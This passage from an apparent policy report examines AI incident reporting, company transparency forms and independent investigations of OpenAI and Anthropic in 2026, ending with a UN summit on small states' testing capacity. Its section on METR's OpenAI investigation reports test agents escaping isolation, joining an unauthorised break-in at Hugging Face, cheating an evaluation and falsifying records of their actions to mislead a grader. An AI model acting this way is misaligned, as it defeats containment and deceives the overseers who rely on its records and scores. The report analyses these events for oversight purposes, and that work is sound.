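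The 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues studied had the same problem. They ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and a third relied heavily on links. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned, and they rarely gave figures such as error rates. Developers under intense public scrutiny had more staff to write the answers but sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms. Some answers were vague because many of the questions asked only whether an organisation did something.

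The 2026 version of the OECD's reporting framework, *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, combines tick boxes with written explanations, which makes practices easier to compare, as the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains. It replaces the open question about testing with separate boxes for testing by staff and by independent outsiders. Other questions cover whether a national AI safety institute took part, who decides on release and what evidence they need. Another box covers tests in under-represented languages, which companies can specify. A government could then check whether any supplier claims to have tested in a language its citizens use.

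The new form already allows some useful counts that nobody could have made reliably from the free-form answers of 2025. Of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026, 26 build or use AI agents. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 20 of those 26 reported specific ways of identifying the risks of agents, and only eight described assessing the whole system, including the agent's tools, data and surroundings. A fuller analysis will cover reports that arrive by 15 January 2027.

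### Incidents and hazards

Governments also need to know what has gone wrong. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, give the OECD's definitions. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
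- violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The EU's AI Act has a narrower category, the "serious incident", which covers similar kinds of harm but generally only when the harm is severe. However, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights counts whatever its severity.

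Suppose an AI system that ranks emergency calls gives a house fire too low a priority:

| What happens next | OECD | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A dispatcher notices the mistake in time | Hazard | Not a serious incident |
| Firefighters arrive late and a resident has minor burns | Incident | Probably not a serious incident |
| Firefighters arrive late and a resident dies | Incident | Serious incident |

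One country could therefore record three events where another recorded one, even if both had complete information. The OECD's definition is also broad enough that a copyright violation and a death each count as one incident, so a total is hard to interpret without a breakdown by type and severity.

The OECD's common form for incidents is meant to provide those details. Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible items from four existing sources, including an incident database and a portal for product recalls. They kept the items that appeared in at least three of the sources and added some they considered essential, for a total of 29. These include the date, the harm, the people affected, the industry and the AI system's task. People who work for the system's developer or user can also describe what their organization did to stop or prevent the harm, according to Burges Salmon's *OECD publishes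 paper on AI incident reporting*.

Only seven of the form's 29 items are mandatory. This makes the form manageable for a small regulator or a member of the public, but two reports with only the minimum can be compared on little beyond those items. Each country also decides whether anyone has to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found general support for incident reporting among researchers, but their proposals differed in design and sometimes had conflicting aims.

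### Counting incidents from the news

Most of the OECD's own data on incidents comes from journalists. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses a commercial platform that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes what happens next:

1. The Monitor retrieves events that the platform has tagged with AI-related topics, about 1,000 a day.
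2. A small language model removes events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify the individual articles about each event in the same way. If the articles disagree with the original label, the most common classification wins.
4. Another model writes a summary and records details such as the country, the type of harm and its severity, using three articles from different outlets.
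5. The Monitor compares the new event with the ten most similar ones on record, and a model decides whether they belong together.

The method is cheap and fast, and it does not depend on companies' willingness to report. But it can only find harm that journalists have covered in outlets the platform collects. The OECD acknowledges that the Monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents.

The share of incidents that the Monitor records is likely to differ greatly between countries. Suppose two countries each have 200 incidents in a year. One has a large press with specialist technology reporters, and the outlets the Monitor follows cover 20% of its incidents. The other has a few newspapers and local radio stations, and those outlets cover only 2%. The Monitor would show 40 incidents in the first country and 4 in the second. A government could not correct these totals without knowing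 the two percentages, and nobody can calculate those without an independent count of incidents.

Language can have the same effect. The OECD's description does not list the languages the platform reads or say how accurately its models classify articles in each. If the platform does not collect news in Quechua, it will miss an AI scam reported only in that language. Even if it does, its models may be worse at recognising the story as an AI incident. A country with few recorded incidents may be safe, or it may have little AI, few reporters or a language the platform handles badly.

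Prolonged coverage can also inflate a count. The Monitor adds articles to an event for up to four days, and the OECD warns that it is likely to count later ones as a separate event. A death that leads to a lawsuit months later could therefore appear twice, although the comparison with similar events should catch some duplicates. Even the total is uncertain, because the same OECD description gives the number of incidents and hazards found each day as about 10 in one place and 30 in another.

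Trends over time are also hard to interpret. The OECD changed the Monitor's method in November 2024 and was still reclassifying older cases in September 2025. It also notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using a share partly corrects for differences in press coverage, but it can fall just because newspapers write more about AI companies' stock prices. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sensibly presents its results as changes in coverage. It sorts the reports into 14 themes, some of which are getting more attention and others less. A health ministry could not conclude from a decline in coverage of its subject that hospitals had become safer.

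Reports from people with direct knowledge could fill some of the gaps. In September 2025 the OECD was developing a way for anyone to submit cases on its common form, and it planned to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. These additions will help most where people know about the form and courts publish their rulings, so they could repeat some of the same bias.

### The European Union's legal duty

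Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a company that provides a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. The company normally has 15 days after it learns of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the company does not yet have all the facts, it can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

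Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The EU's code of practice lists what a report should contain, including the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response and an analysis of the cause. In autumn 2025, the Commission published a reporting template for these models and a draft template for high-risk systems.

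The law should produce a more complete record than the press can, at least for severe harm. A company has to report a death in a Maltese village even if no newspaper mentions it, and risks a fine if it doesn't. The authorities can also ask follow-up questions. But reporting still depends on companies recognising that their system caused the harm, and they can dispute whether an event falls under the law, as the argument over OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face shows.

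The AI Office can already enforce the duty for general-purpose models, but the duty for high-risk systems will probably have little effect until the postponed rules for those systems start to apply in December 2027. Governments outside the EU can copy the templates but will not normally see the completed forms, because companies send them to the authorities in confidence.

At an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland on 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with a "practical and flexible approach" among interested countries. The pilot would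 need a common definition of an incident and a common reporting form. The OECD's are obvious candidates, and its category of hazards would let countries share reports of near misses too.

### Whether to trust what companies report

Companies have an incentive to describe themselves favourably, and nobody checks the substance of their Hiroshima reports. Under the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD checks only whether a company is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which assesses AI companies' safety practices, found that public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It concluded that stated commitments were an unreliable guide to what companies do.

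A fixed form makes omissions easier to notice. A company can leave outside testing out of an essay about its own safety work without drawing attention, but on the 2026 form it has to leave a box empty next to competitors that ticked theirs. Six of the 26 organisations with AI agents did not report specific ways of identifying the risks, and a customer can now ask them why. A false tick is also riskier than a vague paragraph because others may be able to contradict it. For instance, the British institute knows whether it tested a particular model. The OECD can remove a company from its list for giving inaccurate information, though someone else would probably have to discover the error.

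The form is therefore better evidence of which practices companies don't claim to follow than of how well they follow the rest. A company could truthfully tick the box for isolating its test environment from outside networks and still have an agent escape. If many customers start to rely on the boxes, companies may adopt the least demanding practice that justifies each tick. When researchers presented a draft system for scoring the reports at a meeting in Tokyo, some participants feared that rankings would distort incentives and discourage companies from taking part, according to an OECD article also titled *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. Companies with the weakest practices can already avoid comparison by not reporting.

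Independent checks would make the answers more useful. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies state which parts of a report were audited, who audited them and what the auditors found. They also suggest that governments take good reports into account when they buy AI systems. Even a ministry with two technical staff could do this by attaching the most relevant questions from the public questionnaire to a tender. It could then write the answers into the contract, so that a supplier that gave false answers would be in breach.

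## Outside investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

The OECD does not verify the answers companies give on its forms. Outsiders can verify some of a company's statements if the company lets them read its internal records. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both gave this kind of access to METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, California.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems without a person directing their individual steps. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July (Sherman, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, 2026), but most of the evidence about the agents' reasoning was in OpenAI's own files. Other governments learned what those files contained from OpenAI's statements, a METR report in August and a brief by the United Nations' scientific panel in September.

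### METR's terms at OpenAI

METR and OpenAI agreed to terms on 29 July. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, started work at OpenAI's offices that evening. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the arrangement in unusual detail.

The investigators asked seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. The first six resemble questions METR had proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh and chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July.

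The agreement left out much of what a government would want to know. METR did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach or the company's plans to prevent another. Agents compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, outside the agreed dates.

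METR had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The company first provided about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and written reasoning), which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice in August, for a total of six days. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they had talked to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, an unreleased research model that OpenAI said it had deactivated.

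The extra visits corrected at least one basic misunderstanding. The investigators had thought a term in the agents' messages referred to a project phase. On the third visit, they learned it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

METR took no payment, but it analysed the transcripts with OpenAI's models, using about $400,000 worth of free credits. OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast the investigators could use the models, eventually to ten times the original rate. Although the credits did not pay anyone's salary, they made METR dependent on OpenAI, which could have restricted the investigation by providing less computing power.

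OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report. OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning to be published, while METR's private report to the company contained more than 100. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. METR admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

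### What METR found and how sure it was

About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had found ways to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% were copies of the research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal its answers.

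The test partly explains the agents' behaviour. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, so agents given those tasks had a reason to look for ways to cheat. But the agents also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment, and joined in anyway. Many tried to falsify the records of their own actions because they wrongly believed that a grader would read them. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents succeeded in falsifying something, always on a small scale.

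METR estimates that it saw slightly more than 90% of the relevant agents' activity. A more serious limitation is that AI did most of the reading. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and it produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. METR found no case in which Sol had lied in its analysis but could not rule it out.

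Governments can rely more on the numbers of agents and messages than on the account of motives, which depends more on Sol's interpretation. Three people could not have covered so much material in six days without AI. Future investigations will probably face the same problem, but using a model from a different company would at least avoid having a model under suspicion analyze the evidence.

OpenAI published its own 38-page report on the same day, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI had also worked with the security firm CrowdStrike. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so METR's involvement does not guarantee that the company's account is accurate.

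### The United Nations brief

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, when world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. The panel says it used disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. The brief covers events from May to July, a much longer period than METR investigated. For most of the additional weeks, the panel had to rely on what the companies disclosed.

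The brief defines loss of control more broadly than the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does, as any failure to steer or halt an autonomous system reliably, even if people eventually regain control. In 2026, the agents bypassed restrictions, cheated on an evaluation, tried to hide it and compromised parts of two companies' systems. The brief separately examines how the same mechanisms could cause more serious harm if agents were more capable. It does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might occur. Like the Safety Report, it describes experts' disagreement about human extinction, and the panel found "no reliable estimate" of its likelihood. The panel warns that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones.

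The press release separated the two less clearly. In it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. METR had not studied how training produced the behaviour, so the claim about training needs support from other research or from OpenAI's own account. A government should ask which of these supports it.

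Some findings also changed between documents. METR reported that some agents had taken part in experiments that risked failing their own tasks, to get information for other agents. The UN brief said they had risked getting no reward, "what they called a 'sacrifice'", for the benefit of the group. A UN News story, republished as Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), said some had opted to "sacrifice" themselves. An official who read only the news story might not realise that the agents had risked a test score. The story gave METR's numbers correctly but did not mention METR or its caveats.

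The two investigations differ in several ways that affect how a government should use them:

| | METR, August | UN panel, September |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About six weeks after the attack ended | Ten weeks after the attack ended |
| Access | Internal records and interviews with staff | Company disclosures, METR's report and other research |
| Review | OpenAI commented and could redact | No UN review or approval; published as an "advance unedited version" |
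| Audience | Mainly technical readers | Governments and the public |

METR had much better access to the evidence than the panel did, but OpenAI had a say in METR's questions and text. The panel could choose its own questions but could not answer those that needed records OpenAI had not shared.

The brief reached institutions that had no access to either company. The UN Economic Commission for Africa reissued the findings in *Key risk factors for AI loss of control came together* (2026). *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026), from Lebanon's National Human Rights Commission, discussed them in Arabic and English less than two weeks after the brief was published. Such a body would have found METR's long technical report much harder to use directly.

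### Faulty models or a careless company

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel blamed the models for the company's failures of security and oversight. They say that agents with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules will predictably look for harmful shortcuts. They also object to language that attributes human motives to software. The panel's brief explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but the critics think the panel forgets this when it describes agents' reasoning or their "sacrifice".

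Tucker and colleagues want more emphasis on legal liability, which would give companies a reason to prevent harm even if no one can estimate the risk of catastrophe. The brief discusses liability but points out that causation and reasonable care are hard to establish for advanced AI. Both explanations could be right, since a company can be careless with a model that also has dangerous tendencies. The panel itself says that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked.

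The available evidence favours the panel's emphasis, partly because of the terms on which METR worked. METR reported that OpenAI paused some evaluations in early July to deal with an earlier security problem and approved their restart on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later. A court or regulator would ask whether restarting them was reasonable, but METR had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The panel therefore had detailed independent evidence about the agents but much less about the people in charge of them.

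### How fast AI research is speeding up at Anthropic

METR's next major investigation was about a trend rather than an incident. AI companies increasingly use AI to develop better AI, and if this makes progress much faster, governments will have less time to respond. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

METR had much more time at Anthropic than at OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. As at OpenAI, METR took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models.

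METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

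The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

The range affects how long governments have to prepare. Progress that would have taken three years at the old rate would take about 28 months at 1.3 times that rate, 18 months at twice the rate and 12 months at three times the rate. A government that needs two years to pass a law would finish four months before that progress occurred in the slowest case and a year after it in the fastest.

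### The case for redaction and its cost

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

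There is a serious argument for such redactions. If the evidence shows how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research, publishing it could help competitors do the same and make the problem worse. A company is also unlikely to open its files to outsiders if it cannot protect its trade secrets. Without a right to redact, Anthropic might have given METR no access at all, and governments would not have even METR's conclusion.

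But information that could help other developers is also commercially valuable to Anthropic, so the company has a reason to hide it whether or not publishing it would be dangerous. Readers cannot tell which hidden passages should concern them.

This drawback is especially serious here because the evidence was hard to interpret. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Another team might have chosen 1.5 or 2.5 as its best estimate from the same material. Governments cannot ask a second team to try, so they have to rely on METR's judgement.

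Others are already drawing strong conclusions from the report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates may be wrong or bottlenecks may appear. An adviser telling a minister how seriously to take this would want to see the evidence about bottlenecks, but could not see all of it.

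Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 illustrates a different drawback, because the public version expressed more certainty than the private one, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the public version, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators.

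In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models were low as of mid-July. However, METR considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. The public risk report did not show how close Anthropic thought it was to that threshold. Disclosing this would hardly have helped a competitor, because a statement of uncertainty reveals nothing about how to build a model. Companies can therefore tell governments how confident they are while still protecting their methods.

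METR's access has not stopped it from criticising Anthropic. In May 2026 METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR found that a survey of how staff used AI had too small a sample and insufficiently detailed questions. Anthropic gave METR more access three months later. This is some evidence that METR is independent, although a company that disliked such criticism could still refuse its next request for access.

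### How to make such investigations comparable

METR's reports on OpenAI and Anthropic appeared ten weeks apart, but a government cannot use them to decide which company poses the greater risk, because one covers agents' behaviour over 18 days and the other covers the rate of progress over two and a half years. Anthropic's models had also hacked outside organisations during tests, but the November assessment was not about those incidents.

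Even METR's reviews of a single company differ in how they treat secrecy. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model. METR received an unredacted copy and discussed the redactions in the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, but does not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

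The most important change would be to give outside investigators a standing right of access. Both companies invited METR in, but a company with worse problems could choose not to. A law could instead require developers to admit qualified investigators after a serious incident. It would have to state clearly that it covers models still in testing, to avoid a dispute like the one over the EU's AI Act. Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

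Investigators also need a fixed list of minimum questions. According to The Decoder, METR's proposed list includes whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. The agreement with OpenAI covered neither question. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests starting with a narrower one that establishes the basic facts. A standard could require both stages and let companies propose extra questions, as OpenAI did, but not remove any or choose the dates.

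A standard page of disclosures would be cheaper, and evaluators could adopt it without waiting for a law. It would list who requested the work, how many people worked on it and for how long, what data the company refused to provide, what the company paid or provided for free, and who could change the text. It would also show how much the company redacted and whether the conclusions depend on the redacted material. METR already publishes most of this, but in different places and formats. With a common page, a ministry with two technical staff could quickly see that METR spent six days at OpenAI and eleven weeks at Anthropic, and that the report from the longer investigation was missing more of its key evidence.

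Governments could also receive a fuller version in confidence, but it would be hard to decide which ones. A company would worry about leaks, especially to states with their own AI developers, and would find it harder to refuse the United States or the European Union than Malawi. Giving the confidential version only to powerful governments would widen the information gap.

One solution would be to let a few trusted experts read the full evidence on behalf of all governments and state publicly whether it supports the conclusions. They could check, for example, whether the 30 extracts that OpenAI allowed METR to publish are representative of the 100 or more in the private report. The UN panel has the broadest mandate for this, but some of its members work for Anthropic's competitors, and the company could hardly be expected to show them its research methods. The panel would have to exclude those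 members or appoint outside readers.

The readers should also be independent of METR. The UN brief drew on METR's investigation, and the European Commission has hired METR as a contractor, so if a government gets similar conclusions from all three, they may rest on the same evidence.

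## The Bridgetown summit and testing capacity for small states

METR could investigate OpenAI and Anthropic because both companies gave it access. A small state is unlikely to get such access, but it still has to decide whether its clinics should use a foreign chatbot and how its banks should prepare for hackers who use AI. On 23 November 2026, the United Nations and the government of Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown that dealt largely with countries in this position. The UN's scientific panel had published a brief the day before on how countries can build their own AI capacity.

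### Who came and what they asked for

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted the summit. The UN expected about 150 people, in person and online, including ministers from Norway and Finland, heads of AI safety institutes, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). 谭 (2026) reported in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, a Chinese-language Xinhua article, that more than 250 people attended. Military AI was not on the agenda.

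The summit's main document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also called for stronger institutions to manage AI risks. They proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country access to basic computing power through regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models.

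Guterres told the summit that no single way of handling AI risk suits every country, but that countries could work together better if they had comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents. He also wanted more openness about near misses. In a Geneva speech in July, published by the United Nations, he had similarly argued that when countries agree on how to test systems and measure risk, "safety travels with the technology". Common terms would have prevented the misunderstanding about "cyber risk" between the two ministries in the earlier example. Governments could build on the OECD's existing definition of an AI incident and the Network's published guide to testing.

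Reports differ on how much Guterres asked governments to do. *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026), an Al Jazeera story republished by Dominican Republic Post, reports that he asked them to "develop within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report carried by allAfrica, reports that he asked them to "begin discussions" on one. Governments could satisfy the second request with a single meeting. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that cannot put these into practice alone. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said it would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems.

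Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to persuade governments to finish the framework. They had not yet chosen his successor when he spoke.

### Mottley's argument

Mottley argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. She wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. In Barbados, that would mean testing in Bajan, the local English-based creole, as well as standard English. allAfrica lists Caribbean creoles among the languages in which models perform far worse and can be less safe.

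Mottley also agreed that a frontier developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She would make this "a condition of the sale". Barbados is a small market, so a company might rather lose it than accept the condition. The Caribbean Community's 14 independent member states would have more bargaining power if they bought together. In a video message, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, argued for something similar on a larger scale, with companies having to accept a set of safety principles before they can sell in a market.

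A kill switch would also protect Barbados only from systems that Barbadians use. An agent attacking a bank in Bridgetown from a server abroad would keep running. And the government would need to find out when a model had become dangerous, which again requires tests, either its own or somebody else's.

### Calls and commitments

The UN planned no negotiated outcome for Bridgetown, though Gill expected pledges. Xinhua reported the appeal for investment without mentioning any sum that a government or company had promised. Most of what came out of the summit, and of the political initiatives that preceded it, consists of requests to others:

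| Proposal | Who made it | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International framework for managing AI risks | Guterres | Request to governments |
| More investment in the global South | Bridgetown Call to Action | Appeal |
| Regional pools of GPUs | Summit participants | Proposal |
| Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building | Guterres | Proposal |
| Mandatory tests of frontier models | Finland, Norway and other states | Joint political call |
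| Frontier AI safety as the main Nordic-Baltic digital priority in 2027 | Norway | Announced plan |

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued the joint call on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) refers to AI systems that had recently got around the safeguards of their tests and exploited vulnerabilities. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the call demands mandatory testing and raises the possibility of an international oversight body.

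Support grew quickly. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the Finnish president's announcement, reports 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed. Participants in Bridgetown urged others to support an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Finnish–Norwegian call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

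Macron's principles come from a separate document, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November. He told the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. Developers' involvement helps because they can change how they test without waiting for a law. But mandatory tests would have the greatest effect in the United States and China, where nearly all frontier developers are based. Al Jazeera thought American regulators were unlikely to intervene soon, and noted that American technology executives had agreed to a voluntary safety code at a meeting with President Trump in September.

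Norway's plan is more modest. It is also more likely to happen, because Norway will chair the Nordic and Baltic countries' cooperation on digital policy in 2027 and can largely set its agenda. The region's ministers have also adopted a statement on relying too much on a few providers for critical digital services, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Even rich small states evidently see this reliance as a problem to handle together.

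### The UN panel's brief on capacity

This is the panel's second brief, after one on loss of control. It describes three routes for a country: use existing AI systems, run or adapt open models, or build its own. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) quotes the panel's view that countries can benefit from "narrower, task-specific AI systems" and that the economic gains from frontier models remain uncertain. The narrower systems have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture.

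A country can adapt a language model at modest cost by using an open model, rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. The panel considers the data the most reusable part of this investment, and also the part that currently receives the least funding. Recorded Tigrinya conversations between nurses and patients, for example, would still be useful after three generations of models had been replaced.

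The panel adds that countries can "sidestep many AI risks" in this way. That is true of risks from a country's own use of a frontier model, such as a hospital's dependence on a chatbot whose owner can withdraw it, but not of risks that others create. A country that uses only small local models is as exposed as any other to fraud and hacking by people with better models, and may have fewer defences. Gill made this point before the summit, citing World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones.

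UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from a network of UN staff, finds substantial performance gaps in many under-represented languages. It also finds that users can get around safety protections more easily in some low-resource languages (those with little machine-readable text). This fits the Network's multilingual exercise, in which most languages scored slightly below English. *Building Safer AI for All Languages*, from the UN's development agency, UNDP, adds that systems tend to be slower in such languages and up to five times as expensive to use as in English. This is probably partly because models break text in these languages into more pieces, and companies usually charge by the piece. At five times the price, a government with a fixed budget could run only a fifth as many tests in its own language as in English.

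Boechat (2026), in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*, cites OECD figures showing that 83% of members have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment. So at least 44% of members have such a body but don't require an assessment. Most OECD members are rich, which suggests that money is not the only obstacle. A poor country could pass a rule requiring risk assessments fairly cheaply, but it would then need people to carry them out. The figures don't measure how thorough the required assessments are, and they don't cover countries outside the OECD.

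### What a small state can test itself

A model's ability to find flaws in software is much the same whether its user is in London or Bridgetown. One good test of each version can therefore inform every government. The quality of its advice to a Barbadian patient depends on the language, the local health service and the law, and nobody abroad is likely to test these unless Barbados asks. This suggests the following division of work:

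| Question | Who is best placed to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does a health chatbot give sound advice in the local language? | The state itself |
| Does a model refuse to write the scams that local criminals use? | The state itself |
| Do clinics have the staff and electricity to use the system safely? | The state itself |
| Could local banks withstand an attack by AI agents? | The state, with borrowed specialists |
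| Can a model find unknown software flaws or help someone make a pathogen? | A large institute with deep access |
| Is a model that its developer uses only in-house dangerous? | A regulator with legal powers, or invited investigators |

A small state can answer difficult questions itself, and its local knowledge is useful even in technical work, such as the fraud tasks that Kenya's institute wrote for the Network. A government that knows which scams its citizens receive can write more realistic fraud tasks than a laboratory abroad.

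Even these tests are too many for a ministry with two technical staff, so it has to choose. It could start with the systems its public services are about to buy, since a bad result can still stop the purchase. It could leave out any question that another institute has answered for the same version and language. It could also follow the advice of France's institute and skip tests whose results would not change a decision.

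Suppose the ministry wants to know whether two chatbots are as safe in the local language as in English. Native speakers write 300 prompts in both languages, which takes 100 hours at 20 minutes per prompt. Each chatbot answers every prompt once in each language, giving 1,200 answers. Two people grade each answer, taking three minutes each, for another 120 hours. The whole test takes 220 hours, or five and a half weeks of one person's work. When a third chatbot appears, the ministry can reuse the prompts and needs only 60 hours to grade the new answers, which illustrates the panel's point about the value of data.

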